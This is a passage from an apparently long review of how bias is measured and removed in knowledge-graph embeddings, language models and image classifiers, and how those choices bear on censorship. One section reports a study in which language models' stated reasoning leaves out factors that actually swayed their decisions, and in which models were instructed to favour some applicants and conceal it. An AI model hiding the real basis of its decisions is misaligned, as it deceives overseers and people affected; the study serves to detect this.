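Two lists of 20 that share five occupations have a similarity of 5/35, or about 0.14. The actual similarities ranged from 0 to 0.18. For the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, the two lists shared no occupations for either men or women. TransE tended to put general occupations such as "sportsman" near the top, while ComplEx tended to put more specific ones there, such as "intelligence agent".

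Longer lists overlapped more, but this can happen by chance when the lists include most of the occupations in the data. For the 80 most male-biased occupations in Kenya, the similarity was 0.70. The Kenyan data contained only 100 occupations, though, and two random lists of 80 out of 100 would have a similarity of about 0.67.

Keidar and colleagues ranked relations rather than occupations, and their parity scores were much more stable from one embedding to another. But Das and colleagues considered the demographic parity score a poor alternative. They argued that it reflects bias in the recorded facts more than bias in the embedding, and that it depends heavily on the classifier and the number of occupations. The first objection matters only to someone who wants to attribute bias to the embedding itself. An operator who wants to know how a finished system will treat people needs to know about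 both kinds of bias.

Schwertmann and colleagues compared precision, recall and demographic parity. Of their three embeddings, TransE had the largest demographic parity gap, DistMult the largest precision gap and RotatE the largest recall gap. These embeddings were so inaccurate that the results for programs that also used a language model are more informative. The most accurate of these programs had slightly higher precision for men (0.51 against 0.49) but higher recall for women (0.43 against 0.31). The test data included only 149 facts about women's occupations, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results still show that the choice of measure can change which gender a program appears to favour, so it matters that Keidar and colleagues' formula measures recall instead of precision.

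Even measures with the same name can differ. Schwertmann and colleagues' demographic parity gap compares the shares of men and women among the people predicted to have an occupation, while Keidar and colleagues' distance compares how often men and women get that prediction. Men made up 85% of Schwertmann and colleagues' test data, and a program that predicted every occupation correctly would have had a gap of about 0.67, larger than that of any program they tested.

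Scores can also depend on details of training unrelated to fairness. Sasaki trained programs on three knowledge graphs with various debiasing methods and three rules for when to stop training. The stopping rule accounted for nearly half of the variation in the fairness scores, about as much as the choice of debiasing method. Two teams could therefore apply the same formula to the same attribute in the same graph and get different scores because one stopped training sooner.

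Researchers have found similar disagreements about language models. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models for nationality bias by three methods, using the same set of nationalities each time. One method used multiple-choice questions, another had a language model judge the answers, and the third measured whether the tone of a model's text changed with the nationality in the prompt. A small Llama model came last on the multiple-choice questions, second when a language model judged the answers, and third on tone.

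A question about a party suggests why. An Iranian friend behaved well, a British friend was rude to everyone, and the model was asked who was a rude guest. The Llama model replied that the question was not answerable. The answer key listed the British friend, so the model lost a point for caution that the other two methods tended to reward. Berrayana and colleagues note that the answer key is debatable, because being rude once does not necessarily make someone a rude person.

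*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) is the largest comparison. It applied ten tests of gender bias about occupations to ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight tests found bias. On the other two, whose questions address stereotypes most directly, nearly all the models gave neutral answers nearly all the time.

But the eight tests gave inconsistent rankings of which models were more biased. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.07, while random rankings would have averaged 0.12. One model refused to answer one of the tests, which left nine models to rank. With so few, the experiment could have missed weak agreement, but not strong agreement.

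Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models that differed much more in ability, to check whether the original models had been too similar to rank. Some of the tests then became more internally consistent, in that a model that did badly on half the questions was more likely to do badly on the other half. But the tests still did not agree with each other, even when the researchers ranked only the six weaker models. This suggests that the tests measure different things rather than the same thing badly.

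The tests also often differed on the direction of the bias. When models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they mostly favoured women. In a similar experiment on social class, they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. When models wrote freely, they kept to the usual stereotypes. An operator who relied on the forced-choice tests might try to make a model less favourable to women, while one who relied on the free-writing tests might do the opposite.

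Even if bias measures agreed with each other, that would not show that they predict bias in practice. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), researchers gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and racism in people. The scores were related to each other much as theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, but their correlations with how sexist or racist the models were in practical tasks were weak or negative. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models that similarly found no reliable link between bias measured inside a model and bias in its applications. This is a particular concern for translational likelihood, because Keidar and colleagues calculate it directly from the embedding.

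*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) presents an exception, a score that researchers calculate from a model's internal representations. For two of Google's Gemma models, the score matched one common measure of bias in their output almost perfectly. But that measure correlated at −0.6 with another measure of output, so a user would still have to decide which of the two to trust.

These studies of language models show that a ranking based on a single measure needs independent support, which Keidar and colleagues did not provide. But the studies mostly compare models, not attributes, so they don't show that a ranking of gender, nationality and languages must be unreliable.

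### Whether a ranking reduces the risk of censorship

A ranking can improve the choice of attribute in two ways. It can draw attention to attributes that people would have missed, such as first names, which appear on none of the four legal lists compared earlier. It also leaves a record that others can check, which an operator who picks attributes by instinct does not. Anyone can see that Keidar and colleagues passed over the highest-scoring relation in Wikidata5m, read their reasons and disagree. Readers can also see the contradiction between the caption and the table, but only because Keidar and colleagues published all the scores.

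However, people still make most of the decisions. They choose the target, the embedding, the measures, the way to average and the candidate relations. The choice of target matters because a relation that has little effect on predicted professions might have a large effect on something else, such as who wins awards. Keidar and colleagues call for measuring bias across a broad set of relations, but they scored the three most common in one dataset and the six most common in the other. These did not include religion, ethnicity or postcodes, even though they give postcodes as an example of a bias that people overlook.

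The available data also limit the choice. Four years later, Sasaki still picked the sensitive attributes by hand, using gender for Wikidata but nationality for DBpedia and another graph, YAGO, because those two had no information on gender. A program that ranked DBpedia's relations could not have picked gender either, because it can't score a missing relation.

The scores also leave out what users would lose if an attribute were deleted, which matters most for censorship. They measure only how strongly the attribute affects predictions. Deleting nationality from a public knowledge graph would remove a fact about almost everyone in it. Nationality's high score in FB15K-237 is not evidence that users could do without that fact, but a censor could cite it as a technical reason for the deletion.

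A dishonest operator could choose a ranking to support a decision already made. With three measures and four embeddings, the first dataset has 12 rankings of the same three relations. Nationality comes first in eight, gender in two and languages in two, so the operator could find a ranking to justify removing any of them. Publishing all 12 rankings, or committing to a measure and an embedding before seeing the results, would guard against this.

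Such a commitment would also bind honest operators, sometimes with bad results. If Keidar and colleagues had promised to remove whatever had the highest demographic parity distance in Wikidata5m, they would have had to remove footballers' playing positions.

Keidar and colleagues did not test whether their method reduces the risk of censorship, but researchers could test this directly by asking teams in several countries to choose which relations to debias and giving the scores to only half of the teams. If the scores made the choices less dependent on local norms, teams with the scores should agree across countries more often than teams without them. Even then, the teams might agree to remove something that the graph's users need, so the researchers would also have to ask those users.

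## Automated searches for biases nobody listed

Keidar and colleagues could score only the relations they had chosen, so their ranking could not include an influence nobody had thought of. Several newer systems search for candidates automatically, and most also remove what they find. If they could do this without any human judgment, local norms would no longer shape the choice of target, and the 2018 warning would be much weaker.

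### Candidates from a language model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may rely on that text to check a decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that the reasoning leaves out. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application but approved a copy that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning described the same level of debt as a serious problem in one case and acceptable in the other, and never cited religion as a factor.

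They tested seven models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software job, approving loans and admitting students to a university. For each task, the search had five steps:

1. OpenAI's model o3 read 30 of the applications and proposed attributes that might sway a decision. It did not see the tested model's answers.
2. Another model wrote two versions of each application, which were meant to differ only in the proposed attribute. A third model rejected attributes whose versions also differed in other ways.
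3. The tested model decided on both versions.
4. The program dropped an attribute if the model had cited it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.
5. A statistical test checked whether the remaining changes favoured one version.

The test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose they differ in 100 of 1,000 pairs, and the model approves only the woman's version in 70 and only the man's in 30. If gender made no difference, we would expect a 50–50 split, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The effect is (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points in the woman's favor.

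Testing many attributes produces some false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of attributes they tested. With 100 attributes, each would need a p-value of 0.0005 or lower, and the example meets that threshold. They also tested in stages, requiring much stronger evidence in the early stages so that they could stop early without adding false alarms.

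### What the search found

The search produced 52 findings, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Every finding about gender favoured women, and every finding about race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they had no direct evidence for this.

Of the 52 findings, 46 concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion, which almost anyone would have listed. The other six involved three attributes that earlier studies of these tasks had not covered. One model preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, and several preferred loan applications written in flawless English or a formal tone. None of the four legal lists compared earlier includes a formal tone.

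In one test, the researchers told a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, and the method detected 34 of 40 such planted biases. It was less consistent with weak biases that had not been planted. In five runs on the same model and task, it found a gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice.

A detected bias can be hard to interpret. The job description did not mention languages, so the preference for Spanish speakers could have been a response to either an extra skill or ethnicity. To distinguish these, the researchers tested four languages on four other models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. This suggests ethnicity played a part, but each test used only 200 pairs, and none of the results passed the corrected threshold.

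The search also excluded an effect larger than any of the 52. Good English raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 21.5 percentage points, but the program dropped it because the model cited it openly in 79% of its reasoning. Some employers could defend this preference, while others might see it as discrimination against immigrants. The program could not flag it for debate because it looks for influences missing from a model's stated reasoning, whether or not they are improper. Grok 4.1 Fast openly speculated about applicants' race, and the search reported no findings for it in university admissions.

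### "Factors that should not influence"

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and they want users to treat a finding as "a candidate for downstream audit, not as a finding of discrimination". But the first step of their method already relied on a normative judgment. They prompted o3 to consider what "a malicious or biased human" might pick up from an application, and to pay special attention to "factors that should not influence the task's output", such as protected attributes.

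A model can't follow that instruction without some standard for what should matter in hiring or lending. Resnik's definition of harmful bias requires somebody to specify which information is unacceptable to use. The researchers delegated part of that job to o3, whose standard depends on how OpenAI trained it.

The instruction tilted the search toward improper factors but did not restrict it to them. The candidate factors for the hiring task also included ordinary qualifications, such as education and experience with Microsoft Office. If the researchers had deleted the instruction and asked for anything that might affect a decision, the list would have been longer and more neutral, and a person would have had to sort the improper influences from the legitimate ones afterwards.

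The search is also limited by the model that proposes candidate biases. It can find a caste bias only if that model proposes caste and can write two convincing versions of an application that differ in it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and let users add their own candidates, but people then have to list those biases themselves.

### Looking for bias in a model's mistakes

If a program can infer possible biases from a model's errors, no one has to list them in advance. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. The operator supplies a trained classifier and images with correct labels, but does not say what the bias might be.

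One of their tests, Waterbirds, uses photographs of birds pasted onto landscapes. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. A classifier can therefore do well by looking at the background, but such a classifier will mislabel a duck in a forest.

The program cuts the images into patches and breaks the classifier's internal activity down into ten recurring patterns, or concepts, for each class. One concept might respond to open water and another to feathers. The program then takes each misclassified image and nudges the internal activity in the direction that would correct the answer. If the classifier relies on backgrounds, correcting a waterbird that it missed tends to switch the water concept on. Correcting a landbird that it mistook for a waterbird tends to switch the same concept off. For the class "waterbird", the score of a concept is:

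bias score = ½ × (share of missed waterbirds where the concept switches on + share of false waterbirds where it switches off)

Both shares are net of changes in the opposite direction. If they are 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues counted a concept as a bias if it scored above 0.55, and subtracted these concepts from the classifier's activity for each new image.

On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy for the worst-handled combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%, and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. Removing the same number of random concepts also raised overall accuracy, to 84.8%, but did not help the worst combination. Methods that retrain a classifier with background labels reach 87% to 93% for the worst combination, though those figures come from a larger model.

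The results of the next test were less clear. The classifier had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the training data linked blond hair to being female. Removing the flagged concepts raised accuracy for the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%, but these concepts correlated only weakly with gender. One concept flagged for the class "blond" responded mainly to pictures of blond hair, the feature the classifier was supposed to detect. Vitry and colleagues think it may represent long hair rather than the colour. If so, the concept is a shortcut; otherwise, the program flagged the right evidence as a bias.

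### A model with no bias to remove

Vitry and colleagues also used handwritten digits in which each number usually had its own colour. Some classifiers learned to rely on the colours. Removing the flagged concepts from these classifiers lowered average accuracy for the worst group from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which images the program had searched. The researchers suggest this happened because colour and shape were too entangled to separate.

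They then tried classifiers that had no colour bias because their training digits were randomly coloured. The table shows the results when the program searched two sets of images and removed whatever it flagged.

| | Concepts flagged, on average | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | – | 95.8% | 88.3% |
| After searching images with the usual colours | 1.4 | 94.8% | 82.4% |
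| After searching images with random colours | 2.1 | 94.0% | 75.5% |

On average, the treatment harmed classifiers that did not need it, though results for the worst group varied widely between runs. According to the paper, the risk of a false alarm was low because no concept in these classifiers scored above 0.7, but the cut-off for removal was 0.55. A cut-off of 0.7 would have left the unbiased classifiers alone, though it might have missed real biases elsewhere. The researchers chose 0.55 by comparing scores with biases they already knew about, which an operator looking for an unknown bias can't do.

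The method also depends on having correct labels. Everyone agrees that a duck in a forest is still a waterbird, so relying on the background is an error. In hiring, the only available labels might be an employer's past decisions. If that employer had favoured men, a program that copied every decision would be counted as making no mistakes, and the search would have nothing to examine. To find the bias, somebody would first have to say which past decisions were wrong.

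### Words that trigger stereotypes

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, automated a narrower choice, namely which words to use to provoke a stereotype. They took four attributes from an existing test: gender, nationality, profession and religion. With help from GPT-4, they compiled adjectives and nouns that might carry stereotypes and put each one into sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is". They then calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible groups:

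H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy H is about 0.69 if the model gives "male" and "female" a probability of 0.5 each, and about 0.33 if it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The program keeps the words with the lowest entropy because they make the model favor one group most strongly.

For one Llama model, the top adjectives for gender included "gentle" and "nurturing", and the top nouns for religion included "extremist" and "apostle". A model that links extremists to one religion has learned a prejudice, but "apostle" has a Christian meaning. Entropy does not distinguish these two cases, just as AMIE+ could not distinguish popes from presidents. Lin and colleagues define a fair model as one that gives every group about the same probability. Applied literally, this definition would require the model to assign an apostle about the same probability of being Christian as of belonging to any other religion.

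The program next estimates how much each neuron feeding the model's final layer contributes to the skew, and holds the top 10% to 40% at a constant value. The researchers tried two ways of making this estimate. On a test that offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to complete a sentence, the Llama model originally chose the gender stereotype 77% of the time. Afterwards it did so 69% or 70% of the time, depending on the method, and it still almost always chose sensible completions over nonsense. Another test includes questions that do not contain enough information, for which the correct answer is "unknown". The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 54.5% to 66.5% or 74.5%, while its accuracy on questions with enough information fell only from 91% to 89%.

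The target for the sentence test is 50%, so damaging a model can improve its score. Lin and colleagues point out that a model reduced to random answers would show very little bias. At one of the strongest settings, the score for gender was 46%, much closer to the target, but the model preferred sensible completions only 71% of the time, down from 100%. The researchers had to decide how much damage was acceptable, and they used half of the test's questions to choose the settings.

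Selecting the words by entropy usually helped. In a test of pronouns, however, one version of the method worked just as well on the Llama model when the researchers took the first word from each group of candidates. Some of the apparent benefit of selecting by entropy may therefore have come from the word list made with GPT-4's help.

### Replacing the list of groups

An early attempt to remove bias without a list of groups drew on social psychology. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) starts from a theory that people stereotype groups mainly by warmth and competence. It finds the directions to remove from an embedding by using word pairs such as "sociable" and "unsociable" or "able" and "unable", rather than pairs such as "he" and "she".

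They tested whether professions ranked in the same order by closeness to different groups' words, such as male and female words. A score of 1 means identical orders. With warmth and competence word pairs and the best algorithm, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.97 for gender, from 0.69 to 0.96 for race and from 0.30 to 0.95 for age. Word pairs specific to each group did only slightly better. However, ordinary projection with the same warmth and competence pairs hardly changed the scores for gender and age, so the algorithm mattered at least as much as the theory behind the pairs.

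The method removes the need to list groups, but its word pairs came from dictionaries based on stereotypes that psychologists had collected from Americans. Omrani and colleagues hope the approach will carry over to other languages and cultures, but they tested it only in English.

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a program predict from the text of an answer whether voters would find it helpful. The answers came from four Stack Exchange sites, where users answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. The researchers wanted to stop the program from relying on clues about the author. The operator of such a site often doesn't know a user's gender or nationality, so they used what people write about themselves.

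Many users do write a short "About Me" text. Let x be the embedding of an answer and h the embedding of its author's text. Averaged over n answers, the following matrix shows how each number in x varies with each number in h:

Ω = (1/n) Σ xhᵀ

The program uses this matrix to find the 50 directions in the answers that vary most with the self-descriptions, then subtracts them all by projection. This single removal is meant to cover everything the texts reveal, without anyone having to name an attribute.

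The table compares this with a method that uses the attribute labels. The gap, in percentage points, measures how unevenly the program recognises helpful and unhelpful answers across groups of users. The results are averages over three language models.

| Site and attribute | Original gap | Gap after removal with labels | Gap after removal with self-descriptions | Accuracy before and after removal with self-descriptions |
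|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow, country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4%, 65.1% |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0%, 57.1% |
| English, country | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 59.3%, 57.8% |
| English, activity on the site | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6%, 61.7% |
| StackOverflow, gender | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7%, 54.3% |

For country, the self-descriptions worked better than the labels on the two technical sites. They worked worse for activity on the English site, and they slightly widened a gender gap on StackOverflow that had hardly existed. The losses in accuracy are larger than they look, because guessing would already be right half the time. On the mathematics site, the program lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

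Shao and colleagues removed bias without using protected attributes, but they still had to sort users into groups to find out whether the gaps had shrunk. They used the locations that users had entered and inferred gender by comparing display names with official lists of baby names in England and Wales. They describe display names and countries as proxies, not true demographic labels. The gender test left out users whose names did not match the lists, probably including many from outside England and Wales. An operator without such proxies could run the method but could not tell whether it had reduced the gaps.

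The method also removes more than demographic clues. An author who writes "I have a degree in linguistics" may give better answers about grammar, so removing traces of that degree could remove signs of expertise. Shao and colleagues treat a user's reputation on the site as a source of bias, because a program might favour established users regardless of how good their answers are. But users earn reputation through votes on their earlier answers, so someone could reasonably treat it as evidence of skill.

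### Where the judgments went

All four 2026 systems automate a step that people used to do by hand. The table shows some of the choices people still made.

| System | Task | Source of candidates | Standard for "unbiased" | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Hiring, loans, admissions | A prompt to o3 and 30 applications per task | The same decisions for both versions | Significance level of 0.05, mentions in at most 30% of changed decisions |
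| Vitry and colleagues | Classifying images | Labelled images, usually split into ten concepts per class | Agreement with the labels | Bias score of 0.55 |
| Lin and colleagues | Completing sentences, answering questions | Four attributes and a word list made with GPT-4 | About the same probability for every group | 10% to 40% of neurons |
| Shao and colleagues | Predicting helpful answers | Users' descriptions of themselves | Equal recognition of answers from each group | 50 directions |

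The seemingly technical cut-offs decide which influences count. A significance level limits how often chance alone will produce a finding, but it does not measure how much harm the influence does. With enough applications, even a tiny preference would reach significance. An operator who cares more about missed biases than false alarms would choose a looser level, and that choice is partly a judgment about whose complaints matter more.

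None of the systems can decide whether an influence is improper. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that decision to the user, who may find it difficult. Their search found that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women for software interviews by up to 5.1 percentage points. An employer who believes in equal treatment would want to remove this preference, while one who wants to make up for past exclusion might keep it. The other three systems go straight from detection to removal, so their designers already made the decision when they chose the standard.

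Automation therefore moves the normative judgment from a list of attributes to prompts, labels, targets and cut-offs. The advantage is that a search can find influences its designers did not expect and apply the same test to all of them. But the judgment also becomes harder to see, because few people would look for a norm in a bias score of 0.55, whereas anyone can dispute an operator's announcement that a program will ignore religion.

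The same tools could make censorship more thorough. Arcuschin and colleagues note that users can direct the prompt towards particular kinds of attribute. A government could use this to search for indirect signs of political opposition that no official had thought to list, then have developers remove them with the erasure methods described earlier.

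## Disclosure, reversible removal and public choice

People who accept that debiasing involves choosing a norm can still try to limit the harm by publishing the choice, letting users undo the removal, or sharing the decision with those it affects.

### What a record of the decision would contain

A useful record would let an outsider reconstruct and challenge a debiasing decision. The table lists some suggested fields, filled in from what Keidar and colleagues published about "given name", the only relation they suggested debiasing in Wikidata5m.

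| Field | Entry for "given name" |
|---|---|
| Task | Predicting people's professions |
| Measures and scores | Demographic parity distance of 0.51–0.63, recall gap of 0.09–0.11 |
| Target value | Not stated |
| Threshold for removal | None |
| Reason | A first name should not normally affect someone's profession |
| Alternatives | "Position played" and "sport" had higher parity distances, but both are related to profession |
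| What users would lose | Not measured |
| Decision-maker | The researchers made the suggestion, and a user who knows the subject would decide |

This paper is fairly open, but it lacks a target and a measure of loss. Both are important, because without them nobody can tell when the debiasing is finished or judge whether it was worth doing.

Kraft and Usbeck recommend several existing kinds of document for knowledge graphs and their embeddings. A data statement describes how people selected the data, which varieties of language it contains, and who wrote and labelled it. A datasheet explains why and how developers built a dataset and how they will maintain it. A model card gives a model's intended use, underlying data, ethical considerations, limitations and a contact for complaints. A developer could complete all three without saying which attribute they erased, which measure led them to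 erase it or who made the decision.

AI companies also publish longer reports called system cards. One from Anthropic has separate sections on political bias, social bias and election integrity. These test results show how a finished model behaves, but a reader who wants to dispute the norm also needs to know why the developer preferred that behaviour.

Records can also cover individual facts. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment in which Gianluca Demartini asked online workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain. Their answers differed widely, and Demartini suggested asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds. A graph that stored both answers with their sources would not have to remove either. But recording their backgrounds could endanger contributors in a country that punishes one of the answers.

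### A published ban is still a ban

Disclosure helps outsiders find mistakes. Because the word list used to filter C4 was public, other researchers could discover that it had removed many harmless pages. Disclosure also lets users know when to look elsewhere for the rest of an answer.

However, disclosure only helps if somebody can act on it. China publishes its ban on content that undermines national unity, but publishing the ban does not change what it removes or who can lift it.

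The information also has to reach the person who sees the output. A pupil looking at an altered portrait of a president needs a label on the portrait, not a model card on the developer's website.

Even accurate disclosures can mislead. *Beyond Debiasing* (Balayn and Gürses, 2021), a report commissioned by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), warns that a company can choose its measure, threshold and groups after seeing the results. It cites a study of companies that sold supposedly unbiased software for screening CVs. Some of these companies tested only for differences between two genders, so their figures could all have been correct even though they ignored social class and disability.

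Independent auditors could choose the tests themselves, but they need access to the system. Balayn and Gürses point out that Facebook banned researchers who had collected data to study its advertising. Disclosure reduces the risk of censorship most when outsiders can check what is disclosed and users have alternatives.

### When a removal can be undone

Publishing the details of a partial removal can make it reversible. When projection removes half of a gender component of 0.6, it leaves 0.3. Anyone who knows the direction and the strength λ, which is 0.5 here, can divide 0.3 by 1 − λ to recover the original. Full removal leaves 0, and nobody can recover the original value from that. A developer who wants users to be able to reverse full removal therefore has to keep the original or store what was taken out.

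Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, built a system that hides sensitive attributes by default and lets users add them back for chosen purposes. They treated gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality as sensitive, but did not claim this list was complete or correct.

Training an ordinary embedding minimises a loss, L_CE, which falls as the model learns to score true triples above false ones. Fisher and colleagues added a penalty for revealing sensitive attributes:

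L = L_CE + w × L_KL

The weight w determines how much the hiding matters compared with accuracy. For P people and J sensitive attributes, the penalty is:

L_KL = (1/PJ) Σ D(G ‖ S)

S is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible values of a person's attribute, G is a target set of probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum covers every person and attribute. For gender, G is 0.5 for male and 0.5 for female. For the other attributes, G gives equal probability to each of the 30 most common values. If the model gives a woman probabilities of 0.1 for male and 0.9 for female, her gender penalty is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. The penalty is zero when the model gives both genders a probability of 0.5.

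The penalty changes only people's embeddings, so the model still learns what "male" and "Catholic" mean. It also learns an attribute vector (a list of numbers) for each such value. When a prediction is on a list of permitted uses, the system adds the relevant vector to the person's embedding. For example, it can use a person's religion to predict whether they are a nun, but not whether they are a banker.

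### Costs and leaks

The permitted uses covered 60 relations and 128 individual professions in Freebase, and 88 relations and 1,411 individual professions in Wikidata. Fisher and colleagues let nationality inform predictions about the languages a person speaks, and gender inform predictions about whom a person married. Where the law recognises only marriages between men and women, the link between gender and spouse follows from a definition, as does the link between gender and being pope. Elsewhere it is a pattern in the data, like the link between gender and being president. Fisher and colleagues leave such decisions to users, who can write their own lists.

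One pass through the training data took 89.4 seconds with the full system, compared with 68.4 seconds for an ordinary embedding and 533.3 seconds for an earlier debiasing method that used neural filters. But finding a good value of w required training a separate model for each value tested.

The next table shows how well the system predicted missing facts and how well it hid gender. The prediction score is the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a right answer counts as 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and so on. A separate neural network tested how well gender was hidden by predicting it from the finished embeddings.

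| Graph | Prediction score before debiasing | After hiding attributes | After adding permitted ones back | Gender accuracy before and after | Accuracy from always guessing the commonest gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K (a small part of Freebase) | 0.680 | 0.671 | 0.679 | 99.0%, 76.7% | 76.7% |
| FB3M (a larger part) | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 99.0%, 78.8% | 77.8% |
| Wikidata | 0.493 | 0.485 | 0.495 | 99.8%, 97.9% | 77.7% |

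The system lost almost no accuracy on the two Freebase graphs while hiding gender well. On Wikidata it barely hid gender at all, so its good prediction score is weak evidence of how debiasing affects accuracy. The researchers had chosen the weights on FB15K and found it too expensive to repeat the Wikidata experiment with higher ones. Higher weights did hide gender on FB3M, but the network could still identify ethnicity 43.1% of the time, compared with 22.7% for guessing.

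Fisher and colleagues explain that such leaks may occur because the penalty responds only to information that the embedding's own simple scoring function can detect. A more powerful program may find information that the penalty leaves in place. They advise testing with a program at least as powerful as any that will use the embedding.

Reversible removal preserves more options than deletion does, but whoever runs the system decides who can use them. A developer who releases the embeddings with the attribute vectors lets others restore the information they need. If a company offers only finished answers over the internet, its users can't restore anything.

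### Letting users drop concepts

A developer can also leave every concept in a model and let each user choose which to remove. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) built image classifiers that first estimate human-readable concepts, such as a bird's wing colour or whether a person has a beard, and then base their predictions on those concepts alone. Users can drop a concept, such as biological sex, without retraining the model.

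To make this possible, training repeatedly hides random sets of concepts. Let c be the list of concept values and m a list with 1 for each concept in use and 0 for each one dropped. The second stage receives both the remaining values and m:

c̃ = [c ⊙ m, m]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists number by number. If c = (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) and a user drops the middle concept, the program receives (0.9, 0, 0.7, 1, 0, 1). The last three numbers mark each concept as kept (1) or dropped (0), so the program can distinguish a dropped concept from an absent one.

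Removing concepts need not make a program less accurate. On a set of bird photographs, the program identified species correctly 76.1% of the time with six well-chosen concepts and 75.3% with all 28. Barker and colleagues also asked 30 participants in the United States which concepts mattered in 30 photographs each. The program did worse with the participants' choices than with random ones, and participants who saw the same photograph differed by an average of 9.6 concepts. The participants were not necessarily bird experts, and they were judging relevance rather than fairness. But the experiment suggests that users may not know how much accuracy a program will lose when they remove a concept.

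Correlated concepts are a more serious problem. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are women, and 80% of the women but only 1% of the men wear lipstick. A user drops "male" but keeps "wearing lipstick". Of every 81 people wearing lipstick, 80 are women, so the program can still treat lipstick as a near-certain sign that someone is a woman. The user could drop lipstick too, but would then have to consider beards, earrings and hairstyles. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain for this reason. They add that a dropped concept has already influenced the rest of the model during training.

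A switch marked "ignore gender" could therefore give users false confidence. It would be more honest for the developer to report how well a new classifier could still predict gender with the switch on.

### Maximum equal approval

Individual switches don't settle what a model should do by default. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that the best answer to a contested question is one that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and presents it as a numerical version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

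People would judge in a survey whether the answer fairly represents their view alongside others. They would not have to agree with it. This is less demanding than public justification, which requires that nobody could reasonably reject the norm itself.

Suppose a debate has two sides, with 80% of the population on one and 20% on the other. Researchers test four answers:

| Answer | Approval on the larger side | Approval on the smaller side | Approval in the whole population |
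|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 20% | 72% |
| B | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| C | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A would win a simple vote, but most of the smaller side finds it unfair. C would win under maximum equal approval, because only C and D have equal approval and C's is higher. This rule protects the smaller side from being outvoted.

But more people on both sides approve of B than of C. Insisting on exactly equal approval has the same fault as making a classifier worse for group A until it matches group B. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval "that all sides can reach simultaneously", which suggests choosing B, because at least 55% of each side approve of it. The two descriptions agree only when researchers can find an answer whose approval is both equal across sides and as high as possible. When they can't, someone has to decide how much inequality to accept.

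Stray rejects training a chatbot never to change anyone's political views, because this would reward it for hiding good arguments. Stray also rejects requiring only true statements, because the chatbot could still choose true statements that favour one side. Stray cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with several language models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. Stray thinks this shift does not prove bias, which depends on whether the models persuaded people with good arguments or by leaving things out.

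### Who counts as a side, and what counts as settled

The rule requires a list of sides before anyone can run the survey. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and suggests that three to five groups may be the practical limit. The list can therefore leave out a small group. In a debate about caste, for example, researchers who divided Indians only by political party might never measure whether Dalits thought an answer represented them. Stray calls the selection of groups perhaps the hardest part of the proposal. Someone could also manipulate the selection by flooding the training data with a position to make it look more popular than it is.

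Balance can also distort settled facts. Stray accepts that constantly adding arguments for a flat Earth would be tiresome, but would include the best ones for a user who believes in it, hoping that the arguments for a round Earth would prove more convincing. That may be a good way to talk to one person, but it would be risky as a general rule because a reader could take equal space as a sign of equal evidence.

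Stray replies that people who value accuracy will not approve of an answer that omits important evidence. This argument holds when both sides share standards of evidence. They may not share them on very divisive questions, and Stray expects that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side. Stray used a small Llama model to write three possible answers to that question, but did not survey anyone about them.

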